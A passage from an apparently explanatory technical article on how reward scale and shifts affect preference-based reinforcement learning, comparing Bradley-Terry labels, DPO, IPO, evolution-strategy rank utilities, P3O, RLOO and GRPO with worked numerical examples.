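$$\sum_k a_k\,(r_{1,k} - r_{2,k})$$

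If one attempt earns at least as much reward as another at every step, and more at one step, it ranks higher whatever positive factor multiplies each step's reward. If each attempt earns more at some steps, the factors can decide which ranks higher. A program that divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread can therefore change the ranking if it updates the estimate during an attempt. Adding up the raw rewards first and then rescaling the total avoids this.

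Adding a constant to each reward can also reverse a comparison if the attempts differ in length. An attempt with two steps and a reward of 1 per step has a return of 2, while an attempt with ten steps and a reward of 0.1 per step has a return of 1. If 1 is added to every reward, the returns become 4 and 11, so the longer attempt ranks higher. The offset in the proof preserves the ranking because it is added once to each return, whereas this constant is added at every step.

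Clipping causes a similar problem. An attempt with rewards (10, 0, 0, 0) has a return of 10 and beats one with rewards (1, 1, 1, 1), which has a return of 4. After clipping every reward to between −1 and 1, as DQN did, the first attempt's return is 1 and it loses. Schaul and colleagues warn that clipping changes the original problem and can make the best behaviour unattainable. Clipping gives some different rewards the same value, but even a transformation that keeps all positive rewards distinct and in order can reverse the ranking. Taking the square root of each reward gives returns of about 3.16 and 4, so the first attempt still loses.

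Skalse and colleagues show that when the comparisons cover stretches of behaviour of any length, multiplying all rewards by one positive number always preserves the order. Any other change to the rewards of possible steps must at least be increasing and keep zero at zero, and even then it can change the order in some environments. Zero must stay at zero because adding a step with no reward leaves the return unchanged. If that step starts to earn a positive reward, a longer stretch that includes it can overtake a shorter one that used to tie with it.

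### Labels that depend on the size of the gap

Everything so far concerns hard labels. A label drawn at random from a Bradley-Terry model depends on the reward gap, and multiplying all rewards multiplies the gap. The last column below gives the number of repeated judgements of one pair at which the better outcome's expected lead equals one standard deviation of the sampling noise:

| Reward gap | Chance that the judge picks the better outcome | Judgements |
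|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 50.05% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 4 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1 |

The better outcome is still more likely to win at every scale, so the order could be recovered with unlimited data, but perhaps not with a realistic amount. If ACE had sampled its labels this way, shrinking a gap of 1 by a factor of 500 would have made them almost pure noise.

Lee and colleagues build both kinds of label into their simulated judges. They multiply the returns by a constant $\beta$, which they call the rationality constant, before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. As $\beta$ goes to infinity the judge gives hard labels, and at $\beta = 0$ it picks at random. Multiplying all rewards by 100 has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 100. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity, in which the reward weights and the judge's randomness can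 grow by the same factor without changing any choice probability. Because choices alone cannot separate the two, the method fixes the scale by requiring the weights to sum to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons between stretches of behaviour, with a known $\beta$, determine the reward of every possible step, while noiseless comparisons determine only an order. The first result depends on judges making errors exactly as the model assumes.

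Real judges may still make errors when the gap in reward is large. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) assumes that people have a constant chance of error, which does not fall to zero as the gap grows. Errors of this kind don't depend on the reward scale, because a judge who flips 10% of hard labels at random gets 90% right whether the gap is 0.01 or 100. They can still hurt learning. Lee and colleagues found that both PEBBLE and their PPO version often did poorly with a judge who made 10% errors, and also with one who sampled labels at $\beta = 1$.

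Multiplying the rewards doesn't affect a person who sees only the outcomes. But as the policy improves, the outcomes may become harder to tell apart, which would make the person's labels noisier even if the reward function stays the same.

Hard labels can also depend on scale through a threshold. One of Lee and colleagues' judges declares a tie when two returns differ by less than a fixed amount, and another skips a pair when both returns are too low. Either rule can help, and on the four-legged walking task both were more useful than perfect labels. But the threshold has to change with the scale. With a tie threshold of 0.1, a pair whose returns differ by 0.2 is ranked, but the same pair would be a tie if rewards fell a hundredfold.

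The second is measurement noise. The invariance proof assumes that the program can still measure the difference between two scores. Suppose each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. A gap of 0.2 then gives the correct label practically every time. If the gap shrinks 500-fold and the error stays the same, the label is correct only about 51% of the time.

### Changes in the order itself

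Some changes in reward alter which outcome is better, so the ranking must change too. This can easily happen when the reward combines several terms. A weighted average is a common way to combine them, but *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) criticises it because many slightly good scores can hide one very bad one.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows how much the weights matter. They compare two responses on two properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The balanced response beats a reference response 90% of the time on each property. The lopsided one does so 45% of the time on the first property and 99% on the second. If the reference scores zero, the Bradley-Terry rewards are:

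| | First property | Second property | Equal weights | First weight doubled | Second weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2.20 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| Lopsided | −0.20 | 4.60 | 4.39 | 4.19 | 8.99 |

With equal weights the responses tie, and doubling either weight breaks the tie. The same happens without any change to the weights if the rewards for one property double while the others stay the same. Drift in a combined reward therefore preserves the ranking only if all the terms change by the same factor, or if the drifting terms are too small to affect the order.

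A change in what the judge values can reverse labels. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* builds a dataset with two simulated users, one ranking responses by helpfulness and the other by honesty, and keeps only the pairs on which they disagree. Switching from one user to the other during training would therefore make every stored label wrong. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model based on GPT-2 predicts the users' choices with about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, because it gives both users the same ranking. A model that infers each user's priorities from a few earlier choices reaches about 75%.

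Retraining a reward model can change both the scale of its predictions and their order. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) measures how much the predicted reward for the same stored step varies between updates, using two simulated walking tasks and ten runs. An added training objective made PEBBLE's predictions steadier when feedback was scarce. But variance doesn't distinguish a change of scale from a change of order. Doubling every prediction would raise the variance without reordering anything, while swapping two nearly equal predictions would barely change it. Measuring the rank correlation between updates, as Cooper and Velasquez did for ACE, would be more informative about whether old preference labels still hold.

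### The arbitrary scale of a fitted reward model

Unlike DPO, many systems first fit a numerical reward model to preference pairs and then run reinforcement learning on its output, so their training again depends on the reward's scale.

The preferences do little to determine that scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding a constant to every score leaves all Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, and Wang and colleagues point out that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities, but consistent labels set no upper limit on the multiplier. If the model ranks a pair correctly, widening the gap from 1 to 10 cuts the loss on that pair from 0.31 to about 0.00005, and widening it further always reduces the loss slightly. With such labels, the final scale therefore depends on factors such as the length of training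 and the penalties it includes. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure and adds a penalty that restrains the growth of the gap.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) rescales the learned rewards every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, chosen by experiment because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to reward scale. The offset also needs fixing, because the preferences don't determine it. Judges in that study compared clips of 25 steps each, so adding a constant to every step's reward would change both totals equally without affecting the preferences. But full games differ in length, so the same constant would favour longer or shorter play, depending on its sign.

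Variational preference learning infers each user's priorities and produces a different reward function for each user. These functions can have vastly different scales, which makes it hard to train one policy for everyone. The paper illustrates this with a preferred state worth 100 and another worth 50, and notes that values of 50 and 0 fit the preference equally well. This example shows a shift rather than a change of scale, since the gap is 50 both times. A gap of 100 would show a change of scale, and would fit almost exactly as well because the predicted probability of the preference is practically 1 with either gap.

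The repair replaces a state's raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other states in the data:

$$r'(s_A, z) = \mathbb{E}_{s_B}\big[P(s_A \text{ preferred to } s_B \mid z)\big]$$

Here $z$ stands for the user's inferred priorities. The new reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the raw rewards for three states are 0, 1 and 2 for one user and 0, 10 and 20 for another. Averaging over all three states, with a probability of one half when a state is compared with itself, gives new rewards of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 for the first user and 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83 for the second. The second user's range is ten times as wide as the first user's in raw rewards, but only about 1.6 times as wide in new rewards. Multiplying the second user's raw rewards by another ten would leave the new rewards almost unchanged.

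So the repair limits the effect of scale without removing it. *InfAlign* (2024) removes it completely for single outputs by replacing the raw reward with the output's position among the reference policy's outputs for the same prompt, also expressed as a number between 0 and 1. No strictly increasing transformation of the raw reward can change that position. However, both methods transform rewards non-linearly, so they can reorder whole attempts, as the square root did, if a task adds up the transformed rewards over many steps.

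In a maze task with simulated users, the preference-probability version of variational preference learning had a higher success rate than raw rewards or two simpler normalisations. Dividing by the largest reward worked reasonably well, but dividing by each user's mean reward failed badly, probably because the offset of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary and the mean can therefore be near zero or negative. Dividing by a mean near zero inflates the rewards, and dividing by a negative mean reverses their order. The reward scale varied between users, not over time, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about drift.

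Krack and colleagues limit the influence of the arbitrary scale differently. They keep a plain success signal as the main reward and add $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ at each step, where $\phi$ is the learned score and $s'$ is the next state. These additions largely cancel over an attempt, so they leave the optimal policy unchanged at any scale of $\phi$, provided that $\phi$ depends only on the state. This guarantee does not strictly apply to their network, because its input is camera images, which can hide part of the state. The scale of $\phi$ also still affects the returns that PPO's critic has to predict.

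## How a ranked pair becomes a policy update

The training algorithm has to set the size of each policy update because a hard label does not determine it. Evolution strategies, a family of search algorithms, had a rule for setting step size more than a decade before DPO.

### Fixed weights for each rank

An evolution strategy keeps a probability distribution over candidate solutions. It draws a batch of candidates, measures how good each one is (its fitness) and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, estimate the direction of the shift from $n$ candidates as

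$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(z_k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_k)$$

where $f(z_k)$ is the fitness of candidate $z_k$. This is REINFORCE without a baseline, so if every fitness value becomes 1,000 times larger, the update does too. To remove this dependence, they sort the candidates from best to worst and replace each fitness value with a utility $u_k$ that depends only on the rank $k$:

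$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{k=1}^{n} u_k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_k), \qquad u_k = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \log(\tfrac{n}{2}+1) - \log k\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max\left(0,\ \log(\tfrac{n}{2}+1) - \log j\right)} - \frac{1}{n}$$

With four candidates, the utilities are 0.48, 0.02, −0.25 and −0.25, no matter how far the best candidate's score is above the others. Wierstra and colleagues also require the absolute values to add up to 1, so that the utilities don't act as a second learning rate. The formula meets this requirement exactly for four candidates and roughly for larger batches, with a sum of about 1.12 for ten. In their experience, the exact values mattered little as long as they followed the ranks, and evenly spaced utilities would also work.

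Sun, Schaul and colleagues (2009) used ranks in *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* to limit the effect of outliers. They explain that when fitness fluctuates wildly, extreme values distort the gradient, which can make the search settle too early or become numerically unstable. If four candidates have fitness 1, 2, 3 and 1,000, for example, the last one has more than 99% of the total weight in the raw sum.

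Ackermann and Peluchetti (2026) write in *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* that ranking is still common in evolution strategies. They give standardisation as an alternative, which subtracts the mean fitness and divides by the standard deviation. Either method cancels a change of scale that affects the whole batch. But standardisation turns the four values above into −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. This gives the update a reasonable size but makes 1 and 3 almost indistinguishable, while evenly spaced ranks keep them clearly separate.

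Wierstra and colleagues treat the utility function as a free parameter, which gives no reason to prefer one set of weights over another. In pairwise losses such as DPO's, the weights follow from an explicit objective.

### From a regularised objective to a pairwise loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual objective for fine-tuning a language model on a reward. For one task $x$, it is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

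The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the policy matches the reference and grows as the policy moves away. The best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

We can check this by writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so no other policy does as well.

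This formula is hard to use directly. $Z(x)$, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, is a sum over every possible output, and for a language model nobody can compute it. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both outputs in a preference pair belong to the same task, so they have the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

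$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on this difference. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the right-hand side into the model, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and maximise the probability of the observed labels. This gives the DPO loss. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as an implicit reward, and they prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every Bradley-Terry reward function up to a constant for each task. Training the policy directly instead of a separate reward model therefore doesn't restrict which of these reward functions can be represented.

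Pan and colleagues follow the same steps for routing and scheduling problems, but they replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy. The reward becomes $\alpha \log \pi^*$ plus a constant for each problem, where $\alpha$ is the bonus's weight. This matches the KL version with a reference policy that makes all solutions equally likely, so their method, Preference Optimization, needs no reference network. It also samples new solutions from the current policy at every step, whereas DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs.

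### What the gradient does to each solution

For a set $S$ of solutions to one problem, the Preference Optimization update is

$$\frac{\alpha}{|S|^2}\sum_{\tau \in S}\sum_{\tau' \in S}\left[g(\tau,\tau') - g(\tau',\tau)\right]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

Here $g(\tau,\tau')$ is zero unless $\tau$ has the higher reward, in which case it is $\sigma\left(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(\tau') - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right)$. The update pushes each solution's probability up for every solution it beats and down for every solution that beats it. Each push is strong when the policy favours the lower-reward solution in the pair and weak when it already favours the higher-reward one.

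If the policy assigns equal probability to four solutions, every sigmoid is 0.5. The best solution wins three comparisons and gets a total weight of 1.5, the runner-up gets 0.5, and the remaining two get −0.5 and −1.5. The pairwise loss therefore starts with evenly spaced weights, like the rank utilities in an evolution strategy, but the weights change as the policy learns to assign the solutions different probabilities.

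How the weights change after that depends on the preference model. Pan and colleagues also try an exponential function in place of the sigmoid. The logarithm in the loss cancels the exponential, so each pair's weight stays constant however well the policy ranks it, and the weights in the update stay evenly spaced throughout training. The Bradley-Terry version did better on routes through 100 cities, but Pan and colleagues suggest the exponential one for problems where Bradley-Terry performs poorly. A constant weight looks riskier in language models, where Rafailov and colleagues report that removing the sigmoid weight from DPO can make the model degenerate.

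The loss depends only on the log-probabilities of the two solutions, so one of them can come from outside the policy. Late in training, Pan and colleagues take a route from the policy, improve it slightly with a standard local search, and train on the pair. Using a hard label avoids two problems that REINFORCE would have here. The gain in reward is often tiny, so REINFORCE would get a weak signal, and it would also have to correct for the improved route not coming from the policy.

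### REINFORCE as a sum over pairs

REINFORCE appears to work on single outputs, but its gradient can also be written as a sum over pairs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, show that for two outputs drawn independently from the current policy,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r_1 - r_2)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2)\right)\right]$$

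Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two multiply one output's reward by the other output's gradient, and they average to zero because the outputs are independent and the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero. Each of the other two equals the REINFORCE gradient, which is why there is a factor of one half.

With the average return of the batch as the baseline, a similar identity holds exactly for any batch of $n$ outputs. If $g_i$ is the log-probability gradient of output $i$,

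$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,g_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<j}(r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j)$$

So REINFORCE and the pairwise loss push along the same direction for each pair, towards the better output and away from the worse one. They differ in the number that multiplies it. Let $m$ be the policy's margin, which is $h_w - h_l$ in DPO and $\log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l)$ in Preference Optimization, and let $\beta$ stand for the temperature in either method. The coefficients are

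$$c_{\text{REINFORCE}} = r_w - r_l, \qquad c_{\text{pairwise}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The table applies both to the two-state example, before and after all rewards rise by a factor of 1,000, with $\beta = 1$ and a policy that has not yet learned to prefer either action:

| | State A | State B | State A, rewards × 1,000 | State B, rewards × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE coefficient | 0.2 | 2 | 200 | 2,000 |
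| Pairwise coefficient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If rewards fell 500-fold instead, as they did in ACE, REINFORCE's coefficient in state A would drop to 0.0004, while the pairwise coefficient would still be 0.5. Neither method in the table has a critic, so they differ entirely because REINFORCE uses reward sizes, as P3O also does. Because the pairwise loss ignores reward sizes, it gives states A and B the same weight, even though the choice in B matters ten times as much.

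Adam would eventually cancel a uniform factor of 1,000 in REINFORCE's gradient, after the overshoot or lag described earlier. It would not restore the balance between the reward term and a KL penalty or entropy bonus in the same loss, because those don't grow with the rewards. With hard labels, the change in reward scale doesn't make the gradient jump in the first place.

The match between the two directions also depends on both outputs coming from the current policy, as the REINFORCE identity assumes. ACE and Preference Optimization meet this condition when they compare the policy's own proposals, but DPO on a stored dataset does not, so its average update can differ from REINFORCE's in which pairs it covers as well as in how it weights them.

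### Win rates as rewards

A ranking can also go into an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, if a program first converts it back into numbers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, do this for models that generate images from text. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ images, and a judge model compares every pair. The reward for image $i$ is its win rate:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{image } i \text{ beats image } j\right]$$

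In a group of four with a consistent order, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their average is always 0.5 and their spread never changes, so these rewards cannot drift however good the images become. For the same reason, they cannot be used to measure whether the policy is improving.

The win rates then replace the reward in GRPO, a method without a critic that standardises rewards within each group. The four advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Their ratio of 3 to 1 to −1 to −3 matches that of the weights Preference Optimization gives to four equally likely solutions. Unlike those weights, the advantages don't shrink as the policy grows more confident.

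Pref-GRPO addresses a problem with scoring each image separately. Reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, so dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation inflates trivial differences. Training on these inflated differences led to images that scored ever higher but looked worse, for example unnaturally dark.

Win rates alone do not fix this, however. Scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 normalise to exactly the same four advantages as win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which the four images would receive even if they were almost indistinguishable. Any benefit in such a group has to come from more reliable labels. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that judging which of two similar images is better is easier than giving each a well-calibrated score. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the judge rather than about ranking itself.

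Pairwise judgements can also be inconsistent. If three images form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has a win rate of 0.5 and the group provides no signal. A program that ranks outcomes by a single score, as ACE does, cannot produce such a cycle.

### Where a scale survives

Hard labels remove the units of reward from the loss, but the loss still has a temperature, a learning rate and a margin, each with its own scale.

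In the derivation, the temperature sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the reference policy. Once hard labels replace the rewards, the temperature no longer does this, but it still controls how far apart the two log-probabilities must be before the weight on a pair shrinks. At a temperature of 0.005, the weight falls to half its starting value only when the better solution is about $e^{220}$ times as likely as the worse one, compared with 1.7 times at a temperature of 2.

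Both values are in the range that Pan and colleagues searched. Temperatures between 0.001 and 0.01 tended to work well for routing problems, and values between 1 and 2 for a factory scheduling problem. Preference learning therefore still requires tuning the temperature for each kind of problem, and the right value can vary a thousandfold. But a change in the reward scale during a run is no reason to retune it.

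The learning rate interacts with the temperature $\beta$. Under plain gradient descent, doubling $\beta$ doubles the first updates, because $\beta$ multiplies the coefficient on the log-probability gradients. Wierstra and colleagues avoided this kind of interaction by fixing the total size of their utilities. In the pairwise loss, the coefficient cannot exceed $\beta$ whatever the rewards are, so if a learning rate is small enough for that maximum, reward spikes will not make it too large. The log-probability gradients can still grow or shrink as the policy changes.

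Margins also depend on output length. The log-probability of a whole output is a sum over its steps, and every step adds a negative number or zero, so longer outputs usually have lower totals. If outputs get longer during training, the typical margin can drift even when the rewards stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues warn that the lower totals can bias a pairwise loss towards short routes in problems where the policy chooses how many places to visit. They divide each total by the number of steps raised to a power, 0.3 or 0.1 depending on the problem. SimPO, a variant of DPO, divides by the number of steps itself, which gives the average per step, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes.

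With hard labels, the margin also has no finite best value, for the same reason that consistent labels leave the scale of a fitted reward model open: a wider gap always lowers the loss a little. What slows the growth is the fading weight:

| Scaled margin $\beta m$ | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.007 |

The pairwise signal thus fades as the policy becomes confident, whereas REINFORCE's signal fades when the rewards become nearly equal. Repeated passes over a fixed dataset produce ever smaller updates. Fresh pairs can restore the signal, because any pair that the policy ranks wrongly gets a weight above 0.5, however small the difference in reward.

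### What hard labels do to the derivation

The DPO derivation assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that the worse output sometimes wins. Suppose the better output wins with probability $p$. The average loss on the pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m) = p$. If $p$ comes from the Bradley-Terry model, this means that $\beta m$ equals the reward gap, exactly as in the closed-form optimum. The occasional wins of the worse output hold the margin at the right size. Hard labels set $p = 1$, and the best margin becomes infinite.

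Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that when a reward model labels each pair of language model responses by comparing their scores, DPO keeps widening the policy's margin instead of moving it towards the difference between those scores. They choose training pairs by how far the margin still is from that difference, so the size of the rewards affects training again.

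No loss can recover the regularised optimum from hard labels alone, because doubling all rewards changes that optimum, as Pan and colleagues' closed form shows, but leaves the labels the same. This insensitivity to scale protects training from reward drift, but it also breaks the derivation. With hard labels, the DPO loss in effect treats every reward gap as infinite, and an infinite gap stays infinite when multiplied by a positive number.

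This weakens one argument for Preference Optimization. Pan and colleagues attribute its good exploration to the entropy bonus in their starting objective, and they measured higher entropy than REINFORCE's early in training. But their labels are hard, so the loss never makes the policy settle at the level of randomness that the bonus would produce. The fading weights and the temperature may still keep the policy varied for longer, which would fit an advantage early in training.

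In language models, the same fault weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference policy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes DPO as ignoring the KL penalty when preferences are deterministic. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds that a separately trained reward model also restrains the policy, and that DPO removes this restraint. It also notes that DPO may produce a policy that always gives the same answer.

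### IPO's finite margin

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) in 2023 to fix this. They consider a family of objectives, set out in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), in which the policy maximises a function $\Psi$ of the probability $q$ that its output wins, minus a KL penalty. DPO corresponds to $\Psi(q) = \log(q/(1-q))$ if the Bradley-Terry model holds. This function is 4.6 at a win probability of 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, and goes to infinity at 100%, where no finite penalty can offset it. IPO uses the probability itself, $\Psi(q) = q$, which never exceeds 1.

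The best policy for IPO's objective is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\left[P(y \text{ preferred to } y')\right]\right)$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed policy that supplies the opponents and $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The expectation is a win rate, so IPO in effect uses the same kind of bounded reward as Pref-GRPO, measured against a fixed set of opponents instead of the current group. IPO does not have to compute these win rates, because it can train on labelled pairs with a squared loss, which *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives in this form:

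$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h_w - h_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The margin now has a finite target, $1/(2\tau)$, and the loss pulls the policy back if it overshoots.

The table compares the methods on the two-state example, with a reference policy that picks each action half the time and with $\beta = \tau = 1$. Each entry is the probability of choosing the good action at the optimum:

| | State A | State B | Either state, rewards × 1,000 |
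|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising reward with a KL penalty | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |
| DPO on hard labels | approaches 100% | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |
| IPO on hard labels | 62% | 62% | 62% |

IPO keeps the invariance and stays near the reference policy, but $\tau$ alone determines how near. It therefore does not recover the 55% and 88% that the reward gaps would justify.

With more than two outputs, the targets conflict. If four outputs have a fixed order, neighbouring ones cannot all be $1/(2\tau)$ apart while the best and worst are also $1/(2\tau)$ apart. When all pairs are equally common, minimising the squared loss gives four log-ratios that, measured from their average, are 3, 1, −1 and −3 times $1/(8\tau)$. Evenly spaced rank utilities have the same proportions, but here the proportions describe the final policy rather than the strength of each update.

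*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* reports that DPO was prone to overfitting in a small synthetic experiment and that IPO could avoid it. This supports the diagnosis, but a toy problem cannot show how much the difference matters for a large model.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* argues that IPO's fix is incomplete. The KL penalty in the original objective covers every output the policy might produce, while DPO and IPO compare the policy with the reference only on outputs in the preference data, so the policy can drift on other outputs without affecting the loss. The objection is strongest when the dataset is fixed. If the pairs are instead sampled from the current policy during training, an output that becomes likely will soon appear in the data, and the loss can then act on it.

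## Methods that drop the critic but keep reward sizes

A critic can fall behind a change in reward scale because its weights carry over from one batch to the next. Computing the baseline from the current batch alone avoids this problem without ranking anything, but it requires several attempts at the same task. Suppose the policy tries both actions in state A of the two-state example, just after all returns rise a hundredfold. The returns are 110 and 90, and their mean is 100, the correct baseline, while PPO's critic would still predict 1.

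### Other samples as the baseline

P3O, a pairwise method from Wu and colleagues, needs only two responses per prompt. The second response's reward works as a baseline because it is independent of the first response and equals the expected reward on average. P3O adds PPO-style clipping to the pairwise form of REINFORCE. The clipping acts on the policy's probabilities, so its limits do not depend on the reward scale.

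REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) extends the idea to $k$ responses. Each response's baseline is the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

RLOO leaves each response's own reward out of its baseline. This makes the baseline independent of that response, which keeps the average update unbiased, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains. With two responses, RLOO is the same as P3O without clipping.

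*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) compares RLOO's baseline to a value function that has no parameters and starts from scratch at every training step. It also describes a baseline that needs less computation, the average of all rewards since training began. This average has no parameters either, but it can lag further behind than a critic. If the mean return is 1 for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 100, the average is only 50.5 after another 1,000 steps. Removing the network therefore doesn't prevent lag unless the baseline also comes from fresh samples.

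Ahmadian and colleagues tested these methods on summarisation and dialogue with Llama and Pythia language models. RLOO beat both PPO and DPO on every dataset and model. When they varied PPO's $\lambda$, reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, where the advantage does not use the critic's predictions for later states, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. But the run with $\lambda = 1$ still had a learned baseline, so this result is stronger evidence against using the critic's predictions for later states than against having a critic. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pre-trained language model concentrates its probability on a few likely tokens, so its updates are less noisy than those of a policy trained from scratch and it has less need for a critic to reduce the noise.

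### P3O's invariance theorem

Wu and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a shift that depends on the prompt:

$$r(y \mid x) - r'(y \mid x) = \delta(x)$$

Preference data cannot distinguish equivalent reward functions, which differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A theorem in the P3O paper states that, for the same prompts and responses, P3O and DPO make identical updates under equivalent rewards, while PPO does not, even with the same initial critic.

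P3O's update uses rewards only through the difference $r_1 - r_2$, so $\delta(x)$ cancels. The version of DPO in the theorem samples new responses during training and labels the first as preferred with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. The shift cancels there too, so it doesn't change the distribution of the labels.

When PPO trains a language model that receives its reward at the last token, replacing $r$ with $r' = r + \delta$ raises that token's reward by $\delta$ but leaves the critic's predictions unchanged. Generalised advantage estimation passes the change back to earlier tokens, multiplied by $\lambda\gamma$ at each step. Because $\delta$ can be any number, it can change the advantages by any amount and even reverse their signs.

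Suppose every return in state A of the two-state example rises by 5 and every return in state B falls by 20. P3O's differences are still 0.2 in A and 2 in B, but PPO's old critic gives advantages of +5.1 and +4.9 in A and −19 and −21 in B. Normalising the advantages over the batch would not remove this error, because the shift differs between the states.

The theorem compares single updates, and a critic that learns $\delta(x)$ removes the difference. Until the critic has learned it, the harm depends on $\lambda$. When $\lambda = \gamma = 1$, the full shift is added to every token's advantage, which adds noise but no bias. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a shift of 5 adds about 3.0 to the advantage of a token ten steps from the end, but 0.4 to one fifty steps from the end. An upward shift therefore favours tokens that lead to shorter responses.

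The theorem covers shifting the rewards but not multiplying them. P3O's update still grows in proportion to the rewards. The theorem's version of DPO also depends on reward scale, because it uses random labels instead of hard ones.

### The 2023 experiments

In 2023, Wu and colleagues compared P3O with PPO and this online DPO on models that are small by current standards. A policy with 6 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and policies with 1 billion and 6 billion parameters answered questions from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models with 6 billion parameters scored the responses. Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for PPO and reused it for the other two methods, which should have favoured PPO, if anything.

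In summarisation, DPO learned faster than P3O, but at equal reward its KL divergence from the original model was 25% higher. In question answering, P3O got more reward than PPO or DPO for the same divergence. GPT-4 judged P3O's answers better than PPO's 57.0% of the time. That comparison used each method's highest-reward checkpoint, where P3O's divergence was higher than PPO's (9.8 against 7.0).

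These results are consistent with the theorem but do not test it, because no run added a shift to the rewards. The reward models were also fixed, so returns could drift only because the policy changed. Besides having no critic, P3O differs from PPO in treating a whole response as one action, while PPO updates token by token.

### Group normalisation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), proposed in 2024, also uses several responses per prompt. It subtracts their mean reward $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

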